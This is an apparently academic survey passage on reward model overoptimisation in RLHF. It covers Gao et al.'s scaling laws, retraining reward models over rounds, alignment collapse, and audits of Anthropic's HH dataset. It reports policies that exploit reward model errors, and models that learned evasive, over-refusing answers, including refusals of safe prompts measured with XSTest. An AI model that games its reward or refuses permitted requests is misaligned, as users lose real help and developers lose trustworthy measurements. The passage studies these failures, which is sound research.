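Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as that stand-in and defined its scores as correct. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, both by picking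 the best of $N$ responses without any fine-tuning and by PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

In both cases the average gold score rose, peaked and fell while the training reward continued to rise. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a training reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused answer about a tornado, with a training reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are noisy, and the gold score on this one later recovered, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

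With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the errors catch up. Each method has its own values of both. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

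| | Best-of-$N$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at | $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Whole gain lost at | 4 times the KL of the peak | 7.4 times the KL of the peak |

For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-$N$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses.

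Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit, so there is no theory behind their exact shape. But they chose the best-of-$N$ curve using data up to $N=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

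Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. One pass over four times as many comparisons was much better than four passes over the same ones, which were no better than a single pass. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL.

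Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to different kinds of error. Random errors in the scores lower $\alpha$ by making quality rise more slowly than the training reward, as in the earlier example where half of the measured gain was real. They expect most of the later fall, captured by $\beta$, to come from responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. New comparisons on the policy's current responses should therefore mainly reduce $\beta$.

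Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL.

All of Gao and colleagues' results depend on the gold reward model being right. Their labels contained no disagreement between annotators. The gold and training reward models also shared an architecture, so they may make some of the same errors, and the researchers couldn't detect a policy exploiting those.

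### Why equal KL is not a fair comparison

Methods differ in how much they optimise per nat of KL divergence, so the common practice of comparing them by plotting quality against KL can mislead. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$N$, both to improve the gold score and to start lowering it. At the same KL, best-of-$N$ might be near its peak while PPO is still improving, and a slightly larger KL could reverse their ranking.

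KL counts every change to the policy, whether or not it affects the reward. A policy that switches from American to British spelling increases its KL from the starting point without getting better or worse. Best-of-$N$ changes the policy only through the ranking of its responses, and its KL grows roughly with $\log N$. In PPO, each step starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty the KL grows approximately with the square of the number of steps. In practice, the KL ranges of the two methods barely overlap. PPO runs can reach 50 nats or more, and best-of-$N$ would need about $10^{22}$ responses per prompt to reach that KL.

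The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the training reward. PPO initially had a lower gold score for a given training reward but later reached a higher peak. This plot is better for comparing methods that share a reward model, since it shows how much real improvement comes with each point of measured improvement.

Neither curve describes rejection sampling as a training method, because the best-of-$N$ experiments did not update the policy's weights. A policy fine-tuned on the winners can pick up changes unrelated to the reward, and several rounds of this may make it behave more like one trained with PPO. The formula $\log N-(N-1)/N$ no longer gives the fine-tuned policy's divergence, so a fair comparison has to measure the divergence from samples.

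### What retraining should achieve in theory

Retraining replaces the reward model before the policy has travelled too far on it. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model in each. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, and the distances add up, the final gold score is

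$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The gain from working in rounds is the last term, $\beta d\log k$. A second round adds $0.69\beta d$, a third $0.41\beta d$ and a fourth $0.29\beta d$, so the benefit shrinks quickly even if nothing goes wrong. The shortfall due to random errors, which is part of $\alpha$, stays the same.

The assumption that distances add up is plausible for PPO, where $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but it fails for rejection sampling. In the idealised three rounds of best-of-4, each round covers a distance of 0.80, for a sum of 2.39, but the policy ends only 1.78 from its starting point. The prediction also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, although a reward model trained on a growing collection of comparisons should improve.

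Retraining the reward model also means that training rewards from different rounds can't be compared. An unchanged policy might score 2.0 at the end of one round and 1.1 at the start of the next. To follow progress across rounds, developers have to score every policy with one fixed reward model or use another common test.

### Four rounds with simulated annotators

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was Pythia-410M, a small open model they fine-tuned on instructions from AlpacaFarm. The training reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human annotators.

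In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold reward model supplied the preferences. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model from the same initial weights each round, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They measured the gold score on 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps. They ran most setups with eight random seeds, but used four for the one that reset the policy and used only the latest comparisons and reward model.

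They varied three parts of the procedure:

| Choice in each round | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, and sampling slightly beat using the latest round |
| Reward that PPO maximises | Newest reward model; the mean of all their scores; the lowest of their scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70M; the mean and the lowest score improved most at 160M |
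| Weights the policy starts from | The original fine-tuned model; the latest policy; a mixture of old and new weights | The original model was the most reliable, and the latest policy did worst |

Pooling the comparisons gave clearly higher gold scores than the alternatives when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats from its starting point. Beyond about 200 nats, policies trained on the first reward model fell below their starting gold score. The fourth-round policies stayed above it, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on.

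By the fourth round, pooling gives the reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and they come from four different policies. The sampling arm used comparisons from every round but kept the total at 1,000, and it did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Most of pooling's advantage therefore seems to come from the larger number of comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 comparisons were too few to train a useful reward model, so the early rounds may have been short of data as well as out of date. A run with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy would show how much of the overall improvement required fresh responses.

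**Combining reward models.** With 70M-parameter reward models, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the newest model. Larger reward models gained more from being combined, and by the fourth round, using the mean or lowest score did nearly as well as training a reward model on pooled data. But combining scores requires running every earlier reward model on every response during PPO, while pooling adds compute only to reward model training.

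The first reward model's scores diverged widely from the gold scores, and the gap narrowed with each round. After three rounds, further improvements were small for most variants. This is consistent with the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' prediction, although Wolf and colleagues' best runs don't follow that calculation exactly because they reset the policy each round. Some overoptimisation remained in every variant after four rounds.

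Average scores can hide part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues also rescaled the training and gold scores to the same mean and variance, then compared their full distributions. The distributions moved apart again at high KL in every round, most quickly in the first. Policy optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses, so errors at the top of the distribution matter more than their effect on the average suggests.

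In principle, the rounds could settle on a stable reward model, one that would stay the same if retrained on the resulting policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees this if small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. PPO doesn't generally meet that condition, because a small change in the reward can lead to a very different policy.

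When each round started from the latest policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Resetting to the original model each round, with the same kind of sampled comparisons, improved the score every time. A better reward model alone was therefore not enough to repair a policy that had already overoptimised.

Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which leaves PPO few alternatives to reinforce and probably makes the new comparisons less informative. Mixing the old and new weights steadily improved results on average, but the most badly overoptimised seeds did not recover.

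A reset discards the damaged weights and keeps the comparisons, but PPO must then repeat the useful part of its training, which limits how far the policy can improve.

These runs optimized the policy unusually hard. The KL penalty was 0.0001 per nat, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes short rounds, and a developer who replaced the reward model before the gold score peaked might be able to keep the latest weights safely. Rejection sampling with a small $N$ also changes the policy less than 6,000 PPO steps do, so there is less reason to reset it. The models are also small, and the improvement from 70M to 160M reward models suggests that the ranking of methods could change with scale.

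### Retraining without new comparisons

Each of those rounds needed new preference labels, which are expensive to collect from people but not from a gold reward model. Llama 2's developers paid for new human comparisons as their model changed. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* instead keeps the original human comparisons and updates the reward model with pairs that need no annotator. In each new pair, GPT-4's answer to a prompt is always preferred and the current policy's answer is always rejected.

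The method follows the design of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another learns to distinguish them from real data. Its objective is

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{GPT-4}}[r(x,y)].$$

The policy is trained to raise its average score, while the reward model is trained to widen the gap between the scores it gives GPT-4's answers and the policy's. To limit how far each model moves, the policy has to stay close to a reference model, and the reward model's predicted preferences have to stay close to those of human annotators.

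In practice, the reward model trains on the usual Bradley-Terry loss over two sets of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{GPT-4}})-r(x,y_{\pi})\big)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The first term contains the new pairs, and the second, weighted by $\beta_2$, contains the original human comparisons. The reward model had about 20,000 HH prompts, separate from the policy's. Before each of three rounds of best-of-4 rejection sampling, the policy, Alpaca-7B, wrote new responses to these prompts, and a fresh copy of LLaMA-7B became the next reward model.

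The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human choice on HH test pairs. Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted preference probabilities and the observed frequencies.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
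| Adversarial, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| Further training without the new pairs | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| Adversarial, without the human comparisons | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Sequential, round 1 | 64.2% | 0.057 |
| Sequential, round 2 | 63.6% | 0.087 |
| Sequential, round 3 | 64.2% | 0.093 |

The first adversarial round raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the next two added 0.3 and 0.5. With about 4,700 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of around 0.7 points. The initial gain is convincing, but the later ones could be noise, although accuracies on a separate validation set of 10,000 pairs fell in the same order. A reward model trained on the whole HH training set, which has more than four times as many human comparisons, reached 72.3%.

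When the reward model was trained without the human comparisons, its accuracy on human preferences fell to 56.6%, not far above chance. Without them, it only has to distinguish GPT-4's writing from a 7B model's, which it can do from surface features such as style.

**Sequential updating.** The last three rows come from a version that used less compute because each round continued training the previous reward model instead of starting again from LLaMA. This version produced the policy with the highest average test score in the second round but failed to improve the policy in the third.

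This failure couldn't have been predicted from the reward model's accuracy, which was slightly higher in the third round than in the second. Its calibration error had been rising throughout, but poor calibration alone can't explain why rejection sampling failed. If the reward model had only become overconfident, by stretching all its score differences, the same one of the four responses would still have scored highest. It must have ranked the policy's new responses badly in a way that didn't show up on the HH test pairs. Overfitting from repeated training on the same human comparisons would explain both the poor rankings and the overconfidence. Wolf and colleagues also trained every reward model from the same initial weights, which keeps this overfitting from accumulating across rounds.

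### GPT-4's answers or adaptation to the policy?

GPT-4's answers add new information about what a good response looks like, which could make the reward model more accurate even without adapting it to the changing policy. The paper, however, attributes the accuracy gain to that adaptation.

The timing of the gain supports this objection. About four-fifths of the improvement in accuracy came in the first round. The rejected responses in that round came from the original Alpaca, before any preference training, so there was no shifted policy to adapt to yet. Using responses from a different starting model, based on Llama 2, changed first-round accuracy by only 0.3 points. The control without the new pairs doesn't settle the question, because it removes both GPT-4's answers and the policy's responses.

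A comparison of policies supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning Alpaca directly on GPT-4's answers raised its score on the test reward model from 0.92 to 1.67, while one round of rejection sampling reached 1.20 with the ordinary reward model and 1.25 with the adversarial one. GPT-4's answers therefore improved the policy far more when it was trained to imitate them than when they were used to train the reward model for rejection sampling.

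*Adversarial Preference Optimization* draws the opposite conclusion, because policies trained with RRHF and DPO scored higher than those fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the answers either. Alpaca scored 1.84 after DPO with the ordinary reward model, which wasn't trained on those answers, and 1.92 with the adversarial one. After RRHF, it scored only 1.54 even with the adversarial reward model, which is lower than after plain fine-tuning.

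Adaptation may still contribute. The HH test pairs contain responses from other models, so accuracy on them doesn't measure whether a reward model has become better at judging the current policy. The advantage of adversarial rejection sampling over ordinary rejection sampling also grew over three rounds, as we would expect if adaptation helped. But a reward model that was better from the start could produce the same pattern by selecting better responses in each round. Keeping the first adversarial reward model for all three rounds would separate the two explanations.

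Xu and colleagues, whose pessimistic reward model improved best-of-$N$ selection on Reddit summaries, show that an adversarial method can work without answers from a stronger model, since their reference responses come from an ordinary fine-tuned policy. Among all best-of-$N$ policies with the same sampler, the one that selects by a given reward model scores highest on it, so the method can update the reward model against a new opposing policy at every step without training a policy. PPO on the finished reward model then produced good summaries without a KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from the original data.

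However, their reward model stays fixed once policy training begins, and the theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose responses are well represented in the original comparisons. The method keeps one reward model useful for longer, but a policy trained over several rounds may still produce responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

### When retraining reinforces the errors

Fresh labels don't guarantee a better reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse a loop in which the policy's responses exploit an error in the reward model, those responses become the next training data, and retraining makes the error worse. They call the result alignment collapse.

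Their argument starts from what ordinary policy optimisation leaves out. Each response earns a reward now, and it also changes the reward model once it enters the training data. The full gradient of the policy's objective includes this second effect, but PPO and rejection sampling treat the reward model as fixed. For a reward model trained to predict a true score $U$ with squared error, a simplified version of the missing term is

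$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\lVert\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The term lowers the effective reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. It has the most influence where one training example would change the score a lot.

Nobody knows $U$ in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the correction from the last update of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the reward model was probably overrating it, and the method subtracts a further penalty. This assumes the labels are right. If annotators overrate a certain kind of response, the correction will favour it too.

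In a small simulation with a known true score, the standard method first approached the best solution and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent the true score, and using a larger reward model substantially improved the standard method. A small reward model retrained on a few recent samples may lose accuracy elsewhere by fitting them, which would be another reason to keep old comparisons in the pool.

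The language model experiment ran 500 iterations of best-of-8 rejection sampling on Llama-3.2-1B, with a reward model update and a selection step in each. Another copy of Llama supplied the preferences. Qwen3.5-9B then judged the finished policies on 817 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Corrected selection against standard rejection sampling | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
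|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction uses the true preference labels | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from reward model updates | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first row mixes two effects, because a method that uses the correct labels to select responses should do better even if retraining causes no harm. The second row is a fairer test, but the advantage there is small (one-sided p = 0.029). Only the reward model's final layer was trainable, which limits its capacity and makes the predicted failure more likely. The result is encouraging for the correction, but a better selection rule could beat the standard one even if no collapse occurred.

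*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) criticises existing remedies for overoptimisation, including retraining. It argues that most of them make too little use of the information inside the policy, so the policy can keep exploiting the reward model's weaknesses during optimisation. In Wolf and colleagues' runs, that exploitation became much weaker over four rounds of fresh comparisons, provided each round began from the original policy.

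## How helpfulness and harmlessness tests are built and scored

In a simulated experiment, a gold reward model defines quality, so researchers can measure it directly. Outside a simulation, they have to estimate quality from human judgements, and many papers on iterative preference training take those judgements from the HH set. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it.

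### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker wrote a message, read two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

For the helpfulness half of the collection, workers were told to ask for help with any text-based task and pick the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness half, they were told to do red teaming, deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour such as advice on robbing a bank, and to pick the more harmful response. Training treats the other response as preferred. Helpfulness conversations therefore tend to improve from turn to turn, while red-team conversations tend to get worse.

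Anthropic mostly left workers to decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses with broken web links. They also recorded how strong each preference was. The dataset leaves out the weakest preferences and gives the others equal weight.

| Portion | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
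|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant that behaved much like a plain language model prompted with example conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | The same assistant, usually showing the best of 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with PPO and updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

"Rejection-sampled" here means best-of-$N$ selection during the conversation, without fine-tuning on the selected responses. A reward model trained on the base portion selected them.

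About 95% of the red-team comparisons come from the earliest assistant, so distribution shift is a particular concern for harmlessness once a policy has been through several rounds of training. Better responses are also harder to tell apart, so Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with workers' choices on 74% of base test pairs but only 70% of rejection-sampled pairs and 67% of online pairs. Accuracies from two papers are comparable only if both tested on the same portions of the data.

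Anthropic selected its regular workers for how well they wrote and did not screen them for agreement. When researchers later labelled about 320 test comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites agreement of 76% for a collection of summaries and 73% for general instructions. The HH sample was small, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

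A simple model shows what 63% agreement would imply. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and workers and researchers each find it with probability $q$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.63,\qquad q\approx 0.75.$$

Even a perfect judge would then match only about 75% of the workers' labels. So a reward model with 72% accuracy on HH pairs might be close to the highest accuracy possible with these labels, rather than wrong about human preferences 28% of the time.

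### How "harmless" came to reward evasive answers

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the red-team data.

A response like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score. To produce it, a policy only has to recognise a harmful request, which is much easier to learn than answering an ordinary request well. During training, the policy overoptimised harmlessness and probably underoptimised helpfulness. Its harmlessness scores climbed to the top of the range found in the reward model's data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside their range.

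A better response to a harmful request would explain why it is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator". Their data rarely contained such responses, because workers kept steering each conversation towards the worse option. After the first turn, the comparisons showed the model what to avoid but not how to give a sophisticated answer.

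Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues recommend that in future data collection, workers pick the best response even while red teaming. Workers would need clear instructions, because those in an early trial were confused by having to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful response, and they made labelling errors.

The two halves also conflict as tests. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa, because the rule learned from one half often ranks the other half's pairs in the wrong order. Large reward models trained on both halves did well on both, presumably by first identifying which kind of request they were scoring.

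### What audits of the set found

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) labelled about 4,200 conversations, a random 10% of the responses marked as preferred in the red-team half.

| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question, a failure to understand, or a request for more information | 44.5% |
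| Harmful: complies with the request or expresses harmful views, but less badly than the alternative | 43.7% |

These figures depend on the judgement of the researchers, who labelled each conversation only once. A harmful response can still be the better of two, and a reward model can learn from that ranking, so the figures don't mean that 88% of the comparisons are wrong. Harmful preferred responses are a more direct problem for a policy that imitates them. Dong and colleagues' RAFT experiment started from a model fine-tuned in this way, as did one of Yuan and colleagues' RRHF runs. A win rate against the preferred responses would also be a weak test of harmlessness, since many of them are easy to beat.

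Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the prompts into ten topics: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and irrelevant. The last group includes harmless questions, such as whether time only flows forward. The dataset has no severity labels, so a single harmlessness score gives a question about alphabet soup as much weight as one about a violent crime. Reporting results by topic would show whether a policy has become safer or has only stopped using rude words.

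Other papers have looked for wrong labels across the whole set. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels and found that the model's predictions differed from 25% of them. Reversing those labels improved DPO's results, which suggests that more of them were wrong than right. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspicious labels, which flagged 39% of 321,600 samples. The sample total is about twice the number of comparisons Anthropic collected, so it may count the two responses in each pair separately.

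Neither figure measures error directly, because a model can disagree with a label when the worker made a mistake, when the two responses are about equally good, or when the model itself is wrong. *RLTHF* then uses the corrected labels as the truth in its experiments, which favours any method that shares the preferences of the reward model that corrected them.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs before training reward models. As the share of swapped labels rose, predictions on HH pairs moved toward 50% more quickly than those on most of the other collections. The HH labels may therefore have been noisier to begin with. But the responses in HH pairs are also much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, and pairs that are hard to tell apart could produce the same pattern even with careful labelling.

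### Testing for over-refusal

If every test prompt is harmful, a policy that refuses everything gets a perfect score. XSTest, a test suite from 2023, also contains safe prompts that a cautious model may wrongly refuse because of a keyword or topic. For example, such a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

Chehbouni and colleagues used XSTest to measure what models learn from the HH set. They chose three older models without extensive safety training, so that refusals would mostly come from the HH data. They fine-tuned each model on preferred responses and then trained it with DPO, using the helpfulness half, the full set or a filtered set. The filtered set left out every prompt containing one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table gives refusal rates over 25 sampled responses per prompt.

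| Model and training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, helpfulness half | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, full set | 33.7% | 61.2% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 Large, filtered set | 23.2% | 49.2% | 26.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B, full set | 16.0% | 44.2% | 28.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B, filtered set | 17.2% | 39.3% | 22.2 |
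| OPT-2.7B, helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| OPT-2.7B, full set | 26.0% | 62.5% | 36.6 |
| OPT-2.7B, filtered set | 21.4% | 59.3% | 37.9 |

Training on the harmlessness comparisons clearly taught these models to refuse, and to refuse unsafe prompts more often than safe ones. However, GPT-2 Large refused a third of the safe prompts. Some of its apparent refusals may have been confusion, because Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and they noticed that models trained on the full set also apologised more often for not understanding the question.

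Removing the identity terms mostly made the models refuse less overall. For GPT-2 Large, refusals fell by 11 points on safe prompts and 12 on unsafe ones, so the model was no better at telling the two apart. Another test, which inserted each of the 50 terms into the same 50 prompts, gives evidence that models associate particular groups with harm. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full set, refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

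These rates probably don't carry over to much larger models, which can separate the two kinds of request better. But a harmlessness result needs a test like this alongside it, because a model that refuses everything looks the same on red-team prompts as one that refuses only unsafe requests.

### Designing a fair test

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two methods over three rounds using the HH set. A fair comparison needs several precautions.

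1. Divide the prompts into separate groups for training the reward model, training the policy and testing. The division should keep whole conversations together, because comparisons from the same conversation share their earlier turns.
2. Keep the test reward model apart from the training reward model. At a minimum, the two should learn from different comparisons. Different annotators and different pretrained models would make shared errors less likely.
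3. Score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and add safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.
4. Fix the decoding settings, including the temperature, the length limit and the number of samples per prompt. People preferred Anthropic's trained policies when these sampled without top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, so using it would have understated the benefit of training.
5. Train each method with several random seeds, and choose checkpoints and settings on validation prompts. Testing one policy on thousands of prompts gives a precise score for that policy but doesn't show how much another training run would differ.

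Averaging the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of a test can hide a drop in helpfulness. If training raises the harmlessness score by 1.5 points by making the policy evasive, and lowers the helpfulness score by 0.5, the average over equal halves rises by 0.5 even though users with ordinary requests now get worse answers.

### Splitting the HH set into 20,000, 66,000 and 4,700

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* kept about 86,000 training queries after removing pairs with identical responses or equal scores, and these were split almost evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness. The number in each half matches the base portion of the HH set, which suggests that the experiment left out the rejection-sampled and online comparisons.

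| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| 20,000 queries | Human comparisons train the training reward model |
| 66,000 queries | Prompts for the policy; 10,000 of the comparisons also validate the reward models |
| 4,700 test queries | Comparisons test the reward models; prompts test the policies |
| All 86,000 training queries | Human comparisons train the main test reward model |

The first three rows follow the usual advice. The policy trains on prompts that were not in its reward model's training data, and the test prompts are new to both. The weakness is in the last row, where the test reward model's training data includes every comparison used to train the training reward model. Those comparisons made up 23% of the test reward model's HH data. A second test reward model was trained on the same 86,000 queries plus two other preference collections, so it has the same overlap. All the reward models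 also started from LLaMA-7B and used the same training settings.

If the shared comparisons contain a misleading pattern, both reward models can learn it. The policy then exploits the pattern, and the test score rises along with the training score. In the earlier example, a reward model's score is true quality plus an error, each with a standard deviation of 1, and choosing the best of four responses raises quality by 0.73 on average. With no shared error, the test score would rise by the same amount. If half the variance of the error is shared with the test reward model, the test score rises by 1.09, overstating the real gain by half.

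The validation set shows that the test reward model memorized some of its training data. Its accuracy was 75.7% on the validation pairs, which it was trained on, and 72.3% on the test pairs. The ordinary training reward model, which was not trained on either set, scored 63.2% on the validation pairs and 63.0% on the test pairs.

The ordinary and adversarial reward models used the same 20,000 human comparisons, so the overlap doesn't automatically favour either side of the paper's main comparison. It matters more for claims about how much any method improved the policy, or for comparing a method that closely follows the reward model with one that doesn't.

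A better split would have trained a separate test reward model on the human comparisons that came with the 66,000 policy queries, 56,000 of which would have remained after setting aside the validation pairs. In a similar experiment, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then optimised a policy against the first and scored it with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged. Bai and colleagues point out that even this split can't rule out shared failures, since the same workers and language models produced both halves.

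When *Adversarial Preference Optimization* collected answers from GPT-4, about 5,000 requests failed because the conversation violated OpenAI's content rules. The paper replaced each missing answer with one of a few fixed refusals, which it treated as the ideal answer when training the adversarial reward model. This also pushes the reward model towards standard refusals, and a combined score would not show whether the policy had learned to overuse them.

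### Average reward, accuracy and calibration

Averaging a test reward model's scores over thousands of responses takes little compute and can reveal small changes. But the average is a prediction of human preference, and it is meaningful only for comparing policies on the same prompts. Some papers convert differences in average score to Elo, a rating scale from chess, on which one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points. In Anthropic's online experiment, crowdworkers' choices didn't match the Elo gains that the reward model predicted, so researchers can't rely on the conversion for policies trained to score highly.

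Preference accuracy tests the reward model itself. It is the share of human-labelled pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. It doesn't measure how much higher, and noisy labels limit the accuracy a model can reach.

An independent test can show what the workers' labels miss. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on the HHH Evaluation, a set of about 200 comparisons that Anthropic wrote to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model scored 86%, above the human average of 75% reported by another group. Its three high-confidence mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst one, on a question about US presidential elections, it scored a fluent explanation with subtle errors far above an honest "I don't know".

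Expected calibration error checks whether the reward model's confidence is justified. The test pairs go into $B$ bins according to the predicted probability that the first response is better. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ pairs, its average prediction is $e_b$, and people preferred the first response in a fraction $o_b$ of its pairs, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,|o_b-e_b|.$$

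Suppose one bin has 200 pairs, an average prediction of 85% and an observed frequency of 70%. The other has 800 pairs, an average prediction of 55% and an observed frequency of 53%. The calibration error is $0.2\times0.15+0.8\times0.02=0.046$.

A low calibration error doesn't mean that the reward model is useful. If the order of the responses is random, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an error near zero but can't choose between any two responses. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapping 30% of the UltraFeedback labels reduced the error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the reward models became less confident. The average error can also be low when calibration is poor in the bins that matter most. Bai and colleagues found that reward models become less calibrated at high scores, which is where an optimised policy's responses end up.

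### Win rates from an AI judge

Another option is to have a strong language model compare the responses of two policies. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* used GPT-4, which explained its reasons and then chose one response or called them equally good or equally bad. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the positions swapped, to reduce the effect of answer order. A response won if GPT-4 chose it both times, or chose it once and called the pair equal once. If GPT-4 called the pair equal both times, the result was a tie. The stated rules don't cover the case where GPT-4 chose a different response each time, which is the clearest sign of position bias, but counting it as a tie would be natural.

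Swapping the order doesn't remove other biases. GPT-4 may prefer responses written in its own style. The adversarial reward model had learned to score GPT-4's answers above the policy's, so the judge and the training method weren't fully independent.

The instructions also ranked helpfulness above harmlessness, even though half the test prompts came from red teaming. For harmful requests, this ranking could favour a detailed answer over a refusal. Using separate instructions and win rates for each half would avoid this.

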